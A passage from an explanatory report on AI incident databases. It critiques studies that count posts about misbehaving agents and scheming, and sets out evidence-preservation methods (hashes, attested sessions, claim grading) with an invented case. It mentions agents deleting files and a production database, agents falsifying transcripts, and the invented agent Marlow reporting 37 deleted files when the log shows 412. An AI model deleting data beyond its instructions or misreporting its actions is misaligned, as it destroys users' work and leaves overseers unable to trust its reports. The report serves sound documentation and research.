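The baselines also don't account for changes in the quality of posts. Suppose a programmer who used to complain about an agent by posting a joke picture starts attaching a screenshot of the session. The number of posts stays the same, but more of them score 5 or higher. This could easily have happened in February, when people were seeing what such evidence looked like in the matplotlib and email stories.

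The study counts incidents by the date somebody posted about them, which can be later than the date they happened. Amazon's Kiro outage, one of the harms the researchers found, happened in December but became public only in February.

According to the scoring prompt, scores of 7 to 9 should together be "a reliable indicator of trends". But the published trend includes all incidents scoring 5 or higher, probably because the 30 incidents scoring 7 to 9 over five months are too few to show a trend. Monthly counts for the 182 incidents scoring 6 or higher would be a useful check, but the paper does not give them.

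Shaffer Shane and colleagues leave open what caused the increase. They say that estimating how prone models are to scheming would require a denominator, the total number of interactions in which a model could have schemed. Their abstract is less careful and describes a 4.9-fold increase in "monthly real-world incidents", where the heading of the relevant section has "reported" incidents. There is good evidence that well-documented posts about misbehaving agents became much more common that winter, but it does not show that a given agent became more likely to misbehave.

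### Attempts to find a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these factors using public data. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and what period the question covers. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare their growth.

Their worked example concerns conversations between people in the United States and chatbots about suicide or self-harm. No source gives the number of such conversations, so they build an estimate:

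1. They take ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025), of whom about 18% are American.
2. They divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, to include its competitors. This gives about 34 million weekly users in the United States at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They multiply by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
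4. They multiply by the share of undesirable replies, which they derive from OpenAI's published tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
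| Individual cases in those entries | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Undesirable replies per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

By these estimates, the total number of bad replies rose while the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. A count of incidents could not have shown that fall in risk. Mengesha and colleagues label the result "mitigating" and give it medium confidence. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the result kept that label in 58.6% of simulations. The risk per conversation rose in 9.8%, and the trend was too weak to classify in the rest.

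The result depends heavily on OpenAI's own figures, however. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad replies, so the fall in risk per conversation is the improvement OpenAI reported for its own models, weighted by the number of users in each month. OpenAI measured that improvement on conversations it had chosen as "challenging", and ordinary ones may go better. The researchers also assume that rival chatbots improved at the same rate and that the 0.15% from October 2025 applied throughout 2024. The method makes such assumptions visible, which is an advantage over a raw count, but checking a company's figures still requires an independent source.

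The same case shows how much a total can depend on whether incidents or outputs are counted. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each AIID entry contained. The 12 entries for 2025 came to between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, compared with two for 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Most of any total of victims or outputs across the database would therefore come from those two entries.

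For very common harms, such as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead of incident reports. Researchers can also sample the outputs. Suppose an image generator posts a million pictures publicly in a week, and a random sample of 2,000 contains 100 sexualised pictures of real people. The estimate is 5% of a million, or 50,000, with a 95% margin of error of about 10,000 either way. That margin covers only random sampling error, not pictures that users made in private, disagreement over what counts as sexualised, or the risk of extending one bad week's figure to a whole month. Two estimates that differ in any of these respects can be far apart without either being wrong.

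### Correcting for delay and media attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods that health agencies use to track epidemics with incomplete data. The paper tests the methods on 75 self-driving vehicle incidents, which had 565 reports in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025.

The first correction is for reporting delay. On average, reports appeared 170 days after the event, so the most recent months in the database nearly always look better than they were. Nowcasting corrects for this by dividing the number of events recorded so far by the share that would normally have appeared by then. If 40% of incidents usually reach the database within two months, ten recorded incidents from two months ago suggest a true figure of about 25. The correction fails if reporting speeds up, as it may after a scandal.

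Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the miles that companies had reported driving autonomously in California. This is an unusually good denominator, because the state requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to submit records. They had nothing comparable for a second case study, on deepfakes, so they used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that GitHub users had given to eight popular deepfake programs, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. Stars show interest among programmers but don't measure how many fakes are made, because one person with one program can make thousands.

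They adjusted the deepfake counts for media attention using Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. This should remove increases that come only from publicity. It can also remove real increases, because people search more for deepfakes when deepfakes do more harm.

They concluded that their pipeline and all similar ones were inadequate for determining risk. They recommended that panels of experts use the corrected data to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". This is a sensible response to poor data, since a regulator may need to know only whether a problem is growing. But the experts read the same news as everyone else, and the corrected charts may make their impressions seem better supported than they are.

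Abraham and colleagues also give an example of how quickly such a judgement can spread. An AIID blog post in 2026 said that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that the fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

### What happens to the counts in later research

Researchers also use incident counts as data for other studies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) asked whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems go on to cause. They combined the AIID, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository into a set of 9,001 incidents, then compared these with the risk disclosures that companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

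| Step | Incidents left |
|---|---|
| All three databases, after screening and merging | 9,001 |
| At least one company registered with the SEC provided or deployed the system | 2,230 |
| Filings exist from both before and after the incident | 1,901 |
| The company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after | 950 |

Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,129 appear only in the OECD's monitor, so the monitor's tendency to split events affects the total. To limit this, Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to remove hazards and stories in which no AI system caused the harm. They then used software to find similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and the model to identify which ones described the same incident. Their rules treat later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. But a lawsuit more than 45 days after the first report could still be counted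 separately, and further comparisons would catch only some of these cases.

They also told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". That is reasonable for an archive, where a reader can spot a duplicate but cannot recover a lost incident. However, it also raises the incident count.

Errors in the incident count matter more for some findings than for others. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for only 2% of the 169 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to democratic debate. Even if a third of those incidents were duplicates, the disclosed share would still be tiny. The finding that half of all matched incidents went undisclosed is less robust, because that average depends on the mix of incidents the press covered. Five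 companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company except Alphabet, but it is missing because it does not file with the SEC.

Uncertain dates could also weaken the study, because it examines what companies had disclosed before each incident. The researchers had no date for the start of the harm in 865 of the 1,901 incidents, so they used the date in the database, which may be the date of a news story. They report that the results hold with either kind of date.

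The paper's opening sentence describes these records, of which there are more than 9,000, as cases where an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. But the AIID's editors claim only to record allegations, and the coding rules of Allmendinger and colleagues accept harms alleged in a lawsuit or complaint. Anyone who takes the 9,000 figure from that sentence will count those allegations as established harms.

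## How to make an incident record more reliable

Researchers who download an incident database can work only with what somebody saved at the time. Saving evidence is easiest in the first few hours, while the chat is still in the user's account, the session file is on the disk and the post is online. Often only the user can do this, and they may be busy trying to recover lost work. A good procedure therefore asks the user for a few things quickly and leaves the rest to the investigator or editor.

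### Capturing the exchange

If an agent is still doing damage, the user should stop it, then save the records before asking it what happened. A question typed into the same session becomes part of the transcript, and an agent that tries to repair the damage may overwrite files that would have shown what it did. The user should then:

1. Save the whole exchange, including the parts that look dull. For a chatbot, this means keeping the chat and, if the contents are safe to publish, creating a link to the full conversation. For a coding agent, it means copying the session file to another disk before the program deletes it.
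2. Save every tool call with its result. An agent's sentence "I removed the folder" is only a claim, whereas the command and the computer's response are a record of the event.
3. Write down the time and time zone, the product and its version, the model identifier and the settings. Someone who used the model through an API should add the temperature and any random seed.
4. Copy the visible instructions, such as custom instructions, saved memories and project rules, and note whether the system prompt is missing.
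5. List the tools the agent could use, the accounts and permissions it had, and the state of the affected files before and after.
6. Note the conversation or session ID, which helps the developer find its own log, and take uncropped screenshots as a backup.

Most of this list follows Ezell and colleagues, who also warn that an agent's log can miss relevant facts. For example, a log made of browser snapshots may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

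One suggestion is for incident records to link to archived copies of a tool's public documentation from the time of the incident. For example, after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway added a 48-hour delay to the command the agent had used. Someone who reads only the current documentation could therefore misjudge what the agent was able to do that day.

Few users will complete all six steps. The first two matter most, because an investigator can often work out a product version from the date but cannot recreate a lost conversation.

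### Preserving the post and the files

Human rights investigations offer a well-developed model for the investigator's work. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, explains how to collect online material so that a court can use it. The advance version came out in 2020 and the official edition in 2022.

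The protocol's minimum for using a web page as evidence in court is the page's address, its HTML code and a capture of the full page with the date and time. OHCHR also recommends saving embedded images as separate files, along with the poster's details, any comments needed to understand the item, and the name of the person who collected it. For a viral AI failure, the replies are worth saving even if most are jokes, because the poster may have answered questions there about the model or the prompt. The investigator should also archive the page, then open the archived copy to check that it displays the text.

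The protocol separates an evidentiary copy, which nobody alters, from working copies that investigators can search, crop and annotate. The evidentiary copy should stay in its original format, because converting a file to PDF strips its metadata, such as the creation date. OHCHR repeats the usual advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place.

A chain of custody is a dated list of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. A spreadsheet is enough for a small database. One row might show that an editor received a session file from the poster by email at 14:10 UTC on 5 March, and the next might show that she made a working copy at 14:30.

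Several parts of the protocol need changing for AI transcripts. The protocol covers material that anyone can find online, but the original of a private chat is in the user's account or on their computer. The user therefore has to collect it, and the investigator should ask how they made the file and whether they changed anything. If a share link exists, the investigator should open it on their own computer and capture it again. HTML helps to authenticate a page that the investigator loaded, but HTML supplied by the poster is weak evidence because the poster could have edited the page first.

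The protocol's methods for checking pictures don't transfer well either. An investigator can match a building in a video to a satellite image, or estimate the time of day from shadows, but a transcript doesn't show a physical scene. The investigator can instead check whether the developer had released the model by the claimed date, whether the product's interface looked like the one shown, and whether the times of the changes on the user's disk match the tool calls in the log.

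An investigator following the protocol tries to identify who created or uploaded an item. That isn't enough for a transcript, which may contain words from the user, the model, the company that wrote the system prompt and a web page that the agent read. The record should include who wrote each important passage. OHCHR advises investigators to capture a file in its entirety, but even a full transcript can omit hidden instructions, so "complete as displayed to the user" is a more accurate label than "complete".

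### What hashes, timestamps and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code, and changing one comma in a log produces a completely different code. If a file's hash today matches the one an editor recorded on 5 March, the file has not changed since then. This works only if nobody can alter both the file and the recorded hash, so the two should be kept in different places.

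A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Social media platforms often re-encode pictures when users upload them, as OHCHR notes, so an image downloaded from a post will normally have a different hash from the original on the user's phone.

Hashes can also help with private material. An editor can publish a redacted log with the hash of the full version, and a court that later obtains the full log can use the hash to confirm that it is the same file the editor had. But the public cannot check that the redacted copy came from the full log. Hashing each log entry separately and publishing all the hashes would let readers verify the entries they can see. An outsider could work out a short hidden entry, such as a telephone number, by hashing every possible number, so the software should add a long random string to each entry before hashing it.

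A trusted timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. The user sends the file's hash to an independent service, which signs it together with the current time and never sees the file. The timestamp does not show when the conversation took place, and a forger can timestamp a fake. It is most useful when the order of events is in dispute. People may invent similar failures after one goes viral, and a timestamp from before the first viral post would show that a record was not one of these imitations.

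The provider could sign each record with a private key, so that anyone could use the matching public key to check that the text came from its service. A user could then no longer invent a reply, but the provider could still record the wrong model version or leave out an instruction that explains the reply.

Engineers have proposed, through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, formats for signed records. The first goal of *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an IETF draft covering agent conversations, is to assure that a recording matches the conversation that occurred. A signature alone cannot assure this, because it protects a record only against changes made after signing. If a program had signed the transcripts that agents falsified in the Hugging Face case, the signatures would have been valid even though the results were false.

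The draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records of an agent's material actions. A related draft, *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (IETF, 2026), proposes a signed receipt for each action. Entering these receipts in an outside register would make it harder to remove an inconvenient one later.

All three are works in progress, not standards. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele's slides on the conversation draft, describes agent logs as proprietary and vendor-specific, and notes that the IETF has no standard for verifiable records across vendors.

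### Attested web sessions

Without the provider's help, users cannot prove what a chatbot sent them by relying only on TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. TLSNotary (2026), an open-source project, explains that the user's computer and the server share the same secret key during a session, and that the server does not sign what it sends. The user could therefore forge a transcript with any content, and an outsider could not tell it from a real one.

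An attested session solves this by giving part of the key to a second party, called a notary:

1. The user and the notary run the connection together, each holding part of the key. According to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, the user cannot forge the server's responses, and the notary never sees the readable text.
2. The notary signs a record of the encrypted exchange.
3. The user chooses which parts to reveal, and the software produces a proof that they come from the signed record without revealing the rest.
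4. The reader checks the signature and the proof.

IPTF, a privacy project on Ethereum's website, says the guarantee covers the disclosed field, meaning that the service really sent that piece of data. This suits someone who wants to prove a bank balance without showing the rest of the statement. But a chatbot user could reveal a threatening reply and hide the prompt that asked for it, so an editor should ask for the whole conversation. The reader must also trust the notary, because a user who secretly controls it has both parts of the key and can once again forge the exchange.

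The method works without the chatbot company's cooperation. In principle, a user could reopen a saved chat in an attested session the next day, if the service still had it. There is less evidence that people use the method for AI incidents. In a performance demonstration, a browser extension proved the origin of a 200-kilobyte image from ChatGPT within two minutes, but an investigator would need to prove the origin of a long conversation with tool calls.

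| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open | Availability for AI chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | Whether the file was genuine at that point | Anyone can hash a saved file |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain time | When the exchange happened, or whether it did | Anyone can timestamp a saved file |
| Share link | The service displays this text as a saved chat | Hidden instructions and omitted messages | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Le Chat offer links |
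| Provider's signature | The provider signed this exact record | Whether the record is complete and correct | Draft formats exist, but no IETF standard across vendors |
| Attested session | The service sent the disclosed text, if the notary is honest | The undisclosed text | Tools exist, with a demonstration on ChatGPT |

None of these safeguards can show that an excerpt is fair or that someone has identified the cause correctly. An editor has to judge both from the contents.

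### Grading each claim

A single score for each post, like the one Shaffer Shane and colleagues used, helps sort thousands of posts, but it cannot show that a deletion is well documented while the motive is a guess. An incident record is more informative if the editor divides the story into claims and grades each one. The following grades are an example, not an established standard.

| Grade | Meaning |
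|---|---|
| Alleged | Someone in a position to know states it, or an unchecked screenshot shows it |
| Supported | A log, a share link or another detailed record shows it, but the evidence comes from one party |
| Corroborated | Evidence from independent parties agrees |
| Contradicted | Better evidence points the other way |
| Unknown | There is no usable evidence either way |

The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the incident, so even a disaster may be merely alleged. Each claim should be small enough to be true or false on its own. "The agent deleted the database and lied about it" contains at least three claims: that the agent deleted the database, that it made a false statement, and that it meant to deceive.

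The editor should cite the earliest source for each claim, even if a later article is better written. OHCHR recommends calling this source the "first copy found online", since an older copy may have disappeared or circulated in private messages. If a quotation or number first appears in a retelling, the record should cite that retelling as the source.

An incident record should word observations differently from interpretations. "The agent reported 37 deleted files, and the log lists 412" is an observation, while "The agent concealed the damage" is an interpretation and should be attributed to whoever made it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database to distinguish what a source reports from their own inferences, and to attribute those inferences or leave them out. They also want editors to describe what a system could do, such as delete files or send messages, instead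 of relying on a marketing label like "agentic".

The record should also list important unknowns, because readers may otherwise assume that nobody thought to ask. Atherton and McGregor provide a template for cases in which one source attributes an event to AI but nobody has publicly identified the model. They also advise editors to save the exact passage that supports a date, so a later editor can check it without repeating the search.

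The editor should give both the poster and the developer a chance to reply, preferably by asking specific questions. The editor can ask the poster what came before the first visible message, and ask the developer whether the session ID matches its records, which model answered and whether it disputes any particular claim. If the developer doesn't answer, the editor should note that in the record, along with the date of the request, without treating silence as an admission.

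### Corrections

New evidence will change some entries. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to correct errors transparently and to add a note if they change which events an entry covers. A stronger practice is to keep every published version, with its date and a sentence explaining what changed. Someone who cited an earlier version can then show that the citation was accurate and check whether the correction affects their work.

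OHCHR recommends giving people a way to report errors, especially in investigations that reach a wide audience. In an incident database, this could be a button on each entry. The maintainers should also send any correction to everyone they know has reused the entry, since updating it does not correct articles already based on the old version.

Keeping every version can conflict with privacy. If the first version named a private person by mistake, leaving it online repeats the harm. The editor should remove the name from the old version too, and say that something was removed and why. OHCHR warns against deleting data without logging what was deleted, when, why and on whose decision. Most of that log can stay private.

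### An invented example

The following case is invented, including its people, company and product. On 3 March, an account with many followers posts a screenshot from Marlow, a coding agent made by Quillstone. It shows a delete command and the message "Removed 37 unused files." According to the caption, Marlow deleted 4,000 of a photographer's wedding pictures after he had told it to leave them alone, and then lied. The editor publishes this entry the same day:

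> A post of 3 March alleges that the coding agent Marlow deleted 4,000 of a photographer's pictures against his instructions and lied about it. The only evidence is a cropped screenshot of a delete command and a message reporting 37 removed files. The screenshot does not show the user's request, the command's result or the model. The editor has written to the poster and to Quillstone.

Two days later, a search of web archives turns up an earlier post by the photographer himself, with a less tightly cropped copy of the picture. He wrote that he had lost about 400 pictures and, in a reply, that he had copies of most of them. The editor adds a second version:

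> 5 March, correction: The earliest copy found online is the photographer's own post of 2 March. He reported losing about 400 pictures, not 4,000, and said he had copies of most. His screenshot shows the model name marlow-2-mini. He did not mention telling the agent to leave the pictures alone; that claim comes from the later post.

The photographer then answers the editor's message and sends part of his session log, which is missing the beginning. Quillstone finds the session ID in its own records and confirms which model was used, but declines to comment on anything else.

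> 12 March, update: A partial log from the photographer shows that he asked Marlow to delete exports he no longer needed. Marlow deleted a folder of 412 files but reported deleting 37. An earlier command had listed only the first 37 files, which may explain the wrong number. The log starts partway through the session, so earlier instructions are unknown. Quillstone confirmed the model and made no other comment.

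| Claim | 3 March: viral post | 5 March: archive search | 12 March: partial log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow wrote the message in the screenshot | Alleged | Alleged | Supported |
| Marlow deleted files | Alleged | Alleged | Supported |
| It deleted 4,000 pictures | Alleged | Contradicted (about 400) | Contradicted (412 files) |
| The pictures are permanently lost | Alleged | Contradicted for most | Contradicted for most; number lost unknown |
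| The user had told it to leave them alone | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown |
| The model was marlow-2-mini | Unknown | Alleged | Corroborated |
| Marlow reported a false number | Alleged | Alleged | Supported |
| Marlow lied deliberately | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown |

The archive search found no better evidence that Marlow had deleted anything, but it showed that the person who wrote the viral caption was not the victim. Two claims that rested only on the caption were therefore downgraded to "unknown". The log then supported the claim that Marlow had deleted something, but didn't show why. A single score for the whole story would have hidden the fact that the deletion claim gained support while the two caption claims lost it.

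The deletion remains "supported" because the photographer could have edited his log, and Quillstone confirmed only the model. If the company also confirmed the delete command from its own records, the claim would become "corroborated". A hash recorded on 12 March would reveal later changes to the log, but not any the photographer made before sending it.

### Privacy and consent

A procedure that asks for the full exchange will collect far more private information than a cropped screenshot. File names in the invented log might identify the photographer's clients. A real session file can include passwords, medical details or a colleague's emails. The person sending it should first replace any exposed passwords and keys, because redacting a published copy does not make a leaked key safe.

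Under OHCHR's principle of data minimization, investigators may collect only what they need for a stated purpose, and should generally select items by hand rather than collect them in bulk. This conflicts with the need for context, since an editor cannot know whether an earlier message matters without reading it. One compromise is to let one or two people examine the full file, publish only the relevant parts, mark every omission and delete the full file after a fixed period, but nobody can recheck the omitted parts after that.

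Shaffer Shane and colleagues used only language models that do not retain inputs for training. They also limited their study to public posts, reasoning that users had shared them willingly to raise concern among their peers. That reasoning is strongest for the person who posted. It doesn't cover a customer or relative whose words appear in the screenshot, and deleting a username from the post's data does not remove a name visible there. Someone who complains to a few hundred followers may not expect the complaint to appear in a permanent database.

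Consent should cover recording, analysis and redistribution separately. Slides for an IETF working group propose attaching permissions for each of these to an agent's session record. The proposal would also let someone remove a single reasoning entry that contains personal data and keep the rest. This could help when everyone involved can be asked for consent, but an editor who finds a viral screenshot often cannot identify the people in it. In that case, blurring their names is the sensible default. When a victim's identity adds nothing to the account, Atherton and McGregor prefer a description such as "elderly scam victims" to a name.

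An archive faces a difficult choice when a distressed user deletes a post and asks it to remove the archived copy, which is the only evidence of a serious failure. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* recommends checking the law first, then any professional code, and then weighing the options against safety, accuracy and dignity. In this case, keeping the copy would serve accuracy at the expense of the user's dignity. If the law permits, the archive could keep the copy offline and publish a note of what it showed, which would preserve most of the evidence and spare the user further attention.

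### Time, and reporters without technical skills

If a careful record like the invented example took four hours, the 698 incidents from the study of posts on X would take 2,792 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Editors can save time by separating out the urgent tasks, which are archiving the post, hashing the files and writing to the poster. These take a few minutes. Detailed grading can wait, and many minor incidents may never need it.

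Strict rules could also exclude people who can't follow them. A programmer can find a session file and calculate its hash, but a pensioner who received dangerous medical advice on a phone may have only a screenshot, and an employee may not be allowed to copy files from a work computer. A database that accepted only logs would overrepresent technically skilled users even more, and their problems would look more common than everyone else's.

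A form is one solution. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* describes how people can supply metadata by filling in predefined categories on paper or on a screen. For an AI incident, the form could have fields for which app the person used, when the incident happened, what they had asked, what they saw and what harm followed. It should include "I don't know" as an answer so that people do not guess. It should also include a request not to delete the chat, since keeping it requires no technical skill and gives a volunteer time to help them save the rest.

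An editor should lower the grades of claims affected by missing technical details, but should not reject the report because of them. Even if a screenshot and a completed form justify no more than "alleged" for every claim, the editor can record the event, and someone with a log or a similar experience may later add to it.
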